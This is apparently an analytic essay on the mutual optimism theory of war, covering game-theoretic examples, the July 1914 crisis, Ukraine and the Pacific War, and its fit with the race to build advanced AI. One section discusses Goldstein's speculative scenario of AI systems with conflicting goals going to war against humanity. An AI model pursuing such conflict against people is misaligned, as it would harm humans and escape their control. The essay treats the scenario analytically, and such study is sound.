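Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, examine crises in which either side can start a war alone. Peace gives each country half of the prize. Each country may have poison gas and the means to deliver it, gas masks but no gas, or neither. The three are equally likely, and each country knows only its own equipment. The table gives a country's chance of winning:

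| The country has | Enemy has gas | Enemy has masks | Enemy has neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, a country with gas or masks is optimistic, meaning it expects slightly more from war than from an even split. A country with neither is pessimistic.

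But a country's decision matters only if its enemy is not about to attack anyway. In the only equilibrium, countries with gas attack and the others do not, so a country should consider only enemies with masks or with neither gas nor masks. A country with gas has an average chance of 0.6 of beating them, so it attacks. A country with masks has only an even chance, so it stays at peace. Its optimism came from the prospect of fighting a country with gas, which would have attacked regardless.

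Two countries with masks are therefore both optimistic, with estimates that add up to 1.13, yet they do not fight. A country with gas attacks a country with neither gas nor masks, even though their estimates add up to only 0.93.

The second example has no optimists. Two of the three types are equally strong, and each has a 0.65 chance of beating the third, weaker type. All other match-ups are even. The stronger types put their chance of winning at 0.55, but if war costs 0.1, they expect less from fighting than from half of the prize. Peace is an equilibrium, but there is another in which both stronger types attack, and war then happens eight times out of nine. If your enemy will attack unless it is weak, your own choice matters only when it is weak, and then attacking is the better choice. Every type does worse than under peace, so this war looks more like a product of mutual fear than of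 mutual optimism.

Fey and Ramsay think mutual optimism explains little when either side can start a war, because wars also happen with only one optimist, as in the attack on the country with neither gas nor masks. In their 2011 draft, they compare this to offices shared by two students. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is in, the presence of both students cannot explain why it is on.

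The analogy works because the settlement in these examples is fixed. The country with neither gas nor masks cannot appease its enemy by offering more than half, so one optimist is enough to start a war. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, also rejects the test that optimism must be present in every war and absent from every peace, which nobody applies to private information or commitment problems. Debs would count optimism as a cause if it makes war more likely, which seems the better standard.

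### Leaders who miss what a rival's choice reveals

All these arguments assume that leaders draw the right conclusions from how a rival behaves. In *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, Serena (2019) considers leaders who know how often each kind of rival occurs and how often rivals take each action, but miss the connection between the two. If Alice reasoned this way in the dice game, she would know that Bob plays half the time but not realise that he plays only on high numbers. She would keep playing with a 4, and the game would never unravel.

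Serena's own example concerns countries that fight over each other's wealth. Suppose a poor country has a 0.2 chance of beating a rich one, for a prize worth 1, and a 0.5 chance of beating another poor one, for no prize. Rich and poor enemies are equally likely. The poor country's true expected gain, before costs, is 0.1. A naive leader multiplies the average chance of winning, 0.35, by the average prize, 0.5, and gets 0.175. If victory costs the winner 0.4, the naive leader wants war and a careful one does not.

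The naive leader estimates the chance of winning correctly but is too optimistic about the rewards of war. Economists have used the same mistake to explain why bidders pay too much at auctions. Serena concedes that direct evidence of it in national leaders is lacking.

### Resolve and the July crisis

Debs assumes that leaders are fully rational but cannot tell why a rival attacks. The rival may have favourable information about the balance of power, or its resolve may be so high that it will fight even though it expects to lose.

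Take the earlier odds, with B equally likely to be strong or weak. If only a strong B would choose war, A can infer from B's choice that its chance of winning is 0.25, and the two sides' estimates add to 1. Now suppose that half of weak Bs are resolved enough to fight anyway. A third of the Bs that choose war are then weak, so A lowers its estimate only to 0.42. A strong B still puts its chance at 0.75, and the total is 1.17. Some mutual optimism therefore remains even though both sides have drawn the right conclusions. Whether it is enough to prevent a deal depends on the costs of war.

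Debs applies this to July 1914. Russian officials doubted that they would win but preferred war because their resolve was high, so Germany could not infer from Russia's mobilisation that Russia had favourable information about its chances. Public predictions of a quick victory would not have shown what a leader believed either, since he had reason to make them anyway to motivate the troops and help preserve his honour. In Debs's account, German and French leaders celebrated their enemies' decisions to go to war because those decisions justified their own offensive plans.

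This explains how a German leader could have stayed confident after Russia mobilised. It is weaker evidence that mutual optimism caused the war, because on this account Russia was not optimistic.

### How a much weaker side can see a path to victory

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities on a standard index, and most analysts expected a quick Russian victory. Debs notes that Putin's confidence was therefore not obviously irrational. This does not explain how Ukraine could also have seen a way to win.

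Debs's 2024 model has two rounds. In the first, the strong side makes an offer, and if the weak side refuses, they fight. If the battle ends in stalemate rather than settling the war, the strong side makes another offer. Each side is unsure of the other's capabilities and resolve. The strong side begins with a harsh offer, hoping that its enemy will collapse and it will never have to make concessions. The weak side refuses, hoping to survive the first battle and then get generous terms from an enemy that has tired of fighting.

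Neither side can infer the other's capabilities from its behaviour. The strong side makes the same harsh offer whatever its capabilities and resolve, and the weak side may refuse because it is capable or because it is resolved. If both are highly capable, each can rationally believe that it has a better chance of success than the other side thinks. Under some further conditions, their estimates of their own chances of victory also add up to more than 1, although victory for the weak side may mean winning a favourable peace without defeating its enemy.

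Debs's main case is the Pacific War. In 1940 the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's. Japanese officials wrote in September 1941 that it was "well-nigh impossible" to expect an American surrender, but that a great change in American public opinion might end the war. They thought either Japan's military successes in the south or Britain's surrender might bring about this change. Even in 1945, Japan planned to inflict such heavy losses in defending its home islands that the United States would offer better terms.

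The documents show that Japan had a path to victory in mind, but its officials wrote only that they could not rule it out. Other scholars argue that Japan knew the odds were long and fought because it expected to decline under American economic pressure, which would make a commitment problem the cause of the war. Debs's evidence for the American side is mostly Roosevelt's statements from 1943 and 1944. These show what the United States was fighting for by then, but they are weaker evidence of what either government believed in 1941.

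## Whether the theory fits the race to build advanced AI

Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the bargaining theory of war to two possible wars, one between states over who builds advanced AI and one between AI systems and people. The mutual optimism theory fits the race to build advanced AI much less well than it fits these wars, because racing is not fighting. It might still explain the race if companies or states each overrate their chances of building it first.

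### Wars over AI and wars against it

States find it hard to judge how much AI strengthens their rivals. Satellites can spot data centres, but they can't show how capable the models inside are. Two governments that hide their AI capabilities from each other could both overrate their chances in a war, as Russia did against Japan in 1904.

A commitment problem seems the likelier cause of such a war, though. The first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, might become so powerful that nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a nuclear-armed rival might therefore attack the leader's data centres before the project succeeded. Optimism could still play some part, because the rival would have to believe that a limited attack would stay limited.

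But confidence about the race itself would make an attack less likely. As Katzke and Futerman point out, a government that expects to build superintelligence first has less reason to risk a war to stop its rival. Eric Drexler warns in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a state which thinks it is losing might take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. Two overconfident governments might therefore leave each other alone until one realised it was behind. This is the opposite of Blainey's theory, in which agreement about who is stronger keeps the peace.

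In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein cites Blainey and considers future AI systems that roughly match humanity in power and have conflicting goals. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because tests of AI capabilities are unreliable, the weapons would be new and no earlier war would offer guidance. In one of his examples, war destroys 20 per cent of whatever the sides are fighting over. No deal is then possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1/0.8 = 1.25. Goldstein thinks that many people will assume AI can never be more than a docile servant, and so will in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. A deal would then be impossible if the AI side put its own chance even slightly above 0.25.

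Goldstein cites Fey and Ramsay's 2007 paper on the effects of overconfidence, although it argues that mutual optimism cannot lead rational rivals to fight. Their theorem doesn't defeat his argument. He suggests that AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same data, in which case they have no common prior and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't rule out war when people are wrongly certain that they will win. Goldstein's argument is speculative, and AI systems that learn from human writing may judge evidence more like people than he expects. But if a war between AIs and people did occur, mutual optimism would be a plausible cause.

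### How a race differs from a war

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race between around five companies and another between the United States and China. Drexler argues that nobody can justifiably be confident of winning, because breakthroughs are hard to predict and states don't know what their rivals have built or stolen. He doesn't mention Blainey or mutual optimism, and his warning against overconfidence doesn't show that anyone is overconfident. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, mention mutual optimism in their survey of earlier research but don't base their own model on it. Anyone who wants to explain the race by mutual optimism has to develop most of the argument themselves.

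Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't apply directly to the AI race. It covers wars that happen only if both sides stand firm, whereas the race continues unless every competitor stops. A lab that drops out gets whatever its rivals leave it instead of a settlement.

The reasoning behind the dice game is also weaker here. A lab may spend heavily because it is ahead or because it fears falling behind, so rivals can learn little about its strength from its spending.

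The arithmetic changes too, because everyone may lose. Suppose the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster for everyone. Two labs' true chances of winning then add up to at most 80 per cent. If each claims 60 per cent, their claims total 120 per cent, so between them they have overestimated by at least 40 percentage points. If each claims 45 per cent, the total is 90 per cent, which isn't mutual optimism by the usual definition, but at least one lab is still overestimating its chances.

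Labs can also be too optimistic about safety. Suppose two labs agree that each has an even chance of finishing first, but each thinks that its own system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 35 per cent chance. Each puts the overall risk at 20 per cent, which may be right. But each puts its own chance of a safe victory at 47.5 per cent, and the two estimates add up to 95 per cent, when a 20 per cent risk of disaster leaves only 80 per cent for the two labs combined.

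These sums have to stay at or below 1 only if there can be just one winner. If several labs can build profitable systems, estimates that add up to more than 1 may all be correct.

Racing does not show that anyone is overconfident. Suppose five labs compete for a prize worth 100, each at a cost of 10, and each correctly puts its chance of winning at 20 per cent. Each expects to gain 20 − 10 = 10, so all five race. Labs may also earn money from racing, whoever wins. Suppose two evenly matched rivals compete for a prize worth 1, and each would earn 0.1 more by racing than by stopping. Each then expects 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 from racing. Together they would need 1.2 to stop, so no division of the prize could satisfy both, even though neither is optimistic.

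Overconfidence could still make a race bigger. If the cost to each of the five labs rose to 25, labs that correctly put their chances at 20 per cent would each expect to lose 5, and at least one should drop out. If each lab instead put its chance at 30 per cent, all five would stay in and together spend 125 on a prize worth 100. This is probably the best case for applying the theory to the race, but it requires evidence that the labs do overrate their chances.

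### Racing out of distrust

Katzke and Futerman offer a rival explanation, in which states race because they do not trust each other to hold back. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Your state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Your state races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races. If $q$ is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth $10q$ and racing is worth $2q + (1 - q) = 1 + q$. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks $q$ is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. That supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that checks on a treaty could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold depends on the value of mutual restraint. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than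 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back.

Another of their examples shows how distrust can lead a state to race. In it, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. The United States also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It builds because of what it thinks China might do, not because it overrates its own strength.

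*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, pausing alone always makes a state less secure. The measure leaves out the danger of a disaster, so the conclusion follows largely from how the paper defines security.

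Which of the two accounts fits depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning 1 and a disaster −3. Racing against a rival that has stopped is then better than restraint only if the chance of disaster is below 25 per cent. If losing to the rival is also bad, a government that puts the chance at 10 per cent faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one that puts it at 40 per cent faces a trust dilemma. So a government that badly underrates the danger may race even against a rival it trusts. This may be where optimism matters most, though it is optimism about safety rather than about winning.

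Competitors may struggle to stop even if they would all like to. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the danger is high compared with profits, companies prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't easily see whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each company holds out for the others to stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. A more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive in a nuclear standoff, but in the paper's model of the AI race, a worse disaster doesn't discourage anyone from racing, because a competitor that waits does nothing to lower the chance of one. That is a strong assumption, since with only two competitors, one that slowed down might allow the other to take more care.

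*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the model, a frontrunner that is sure of winning may choose to race, though uncertainty about the technology can restrain it. Unlike mutual optimism, this requires only one confident competitor, and its confidence may be justified.

### Do the competitors overrate themselves?

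No lab or government seems to have published its own odds of winning, so nobody can check whether the rivals' odds add up to more than 100 per cent. Public opinion is the next best evidence, and it is mixed. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. In the survey, 12 per cent said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36 per cent said China was, 18 per cent said the two were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure.

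The consultancy Public First got a very different result. Futurism reports that 51 per cent of Americans in the firm's poll thought their country was leading, while 24 per cent chose China and 25 per cent did not know. Part of the gap may come from the options people were given, since Pew let them say that the countries were level. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people in 11 of the 15 countries that Public First polled put China ahead. But Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes that the firm did not poll in China, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with the American one. These polls also measure the views of the public, which doesn't decide how fast to build AI.

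Some American leaders do sound confident. Ferguson quotes President Trump, who said in May 2026 that he had put off an order on reviewing new models because "we're leading everybody" and he didn't want to do anything to get in the way. But a leader who believes he is ahead may be right, and Ferguson thinks about half of Trump's public statements are bluffs.

American executives have more often expressed fear. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes two examples from 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that regulation could slow American industry and let China or someone else make faster progress. The AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang said the United States was in "a relatively precarious position". Both had a commercial interest in saying so, and neither gave odds. Mateusz adds that China's Communist Party had not clearly said whether it wanted to build AI capable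 of dominating the world. This evidence is thin and doesn't show that both sides overrate their chances.

One reason to still expect some overconfidence is that a lab knows its own unreleased models well but can test only the models its rivals have released. Suppose two equally good labs each have an unreleased model six months ahead of their latest release. If each compares its best model with the other's latest release, both will think they are six months ahead. A careful lab would allow for its rival's unreleased models.

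But governments can also overestimate a rival's hidden progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere belief that a rival is months from a breakthrough could destabilise relations between states, because governments would act on rumours.

Competitors may also overestimate how much winning the race is worth, even if they agree on who is likely to win. Mateusz doubts that a lead in AI would let the United States impose its will on China, since it failed to do so against much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

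### Would openness make the race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) casts doubt on the idea that if rivals race because they misjudge each other, showing them the truth should help. In its model, each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's care is 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is worth half as much as winning.

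The table applies their formulas to two teams. Capabilities range from 0 to the maximum shown, so a higher maximum makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
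| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. When each team knows only its own, weak teams take the most risks, so a dangerous winner is likely only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are known to everyone, the leader cuts corners whenever a rival is close behind. This openness therefore makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but it can make the race safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams usually increase the risk. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and full openness, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 per cent.

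These formulas also imply that overconfidence can make a race safer. In the second row, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a level of care equal to half that capability, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5. If it wrongly thinks its capability is 1.5, it chooses 0.75, which halves the chance of disaster if it wins. Optimism has this effect because every team in the model races and chooses only how carefully to do so. Optimism could still do harm by persuading more teams to enter.

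Armstrong and colleagues assume that the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so a higher score only improves a state's chances. If a small lead improves them only slightly, states have less reason to cut corners, and openness makes the race safer. In the case they plot, where enmity is high, openness becomes the more dangerous option only when a small lead greatly improves a state's chances. By their formula, the threshold is roughly where a lead of 0.5 gives a 95 per cent chance of winning.

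It isn't clear whether openness would help or be dangerous in the race to build advanced AI. If Drexler is right that breakthroughs are very hard to predict, luck matters a great deal and openness should help. But if AI systems speed up their own development, a small lead might decide the race, and openness could be dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with earlier races. In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans built missiles quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented much of this buildup. With satellites, however, better information started a race. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority, and it began to race only after the Soviet launch of Sputnik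 in 1957 showed how close the competition was.

A few chosen cases cannot prove the model right, but they fit poorly with the idea that optimism drives races. Americans raced to build missiles because they thought they were behind, and optimism about satellites had slowed them down. Fear that Germany would build the atomic bomb first also drove the work on it. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* similarly found that competitors who fell behind took more risks with safety.

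A leader can also share knowledge as part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, a state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader gives it other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some gaps between the two.

If distrust drives the race, rivals mainly need to know whether the others have stopped. Inspectors could in principle confirm this without revealing how good anyone's models are, which would avoid the danger of showing two rivals how close they are. Drexler proposes this kind of verification, but it is hard in practice. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often expose military secrets.

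Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could avoid this problem, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can already detect. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power. Drexler reports that new methods are already reducing the computing power AI needs.
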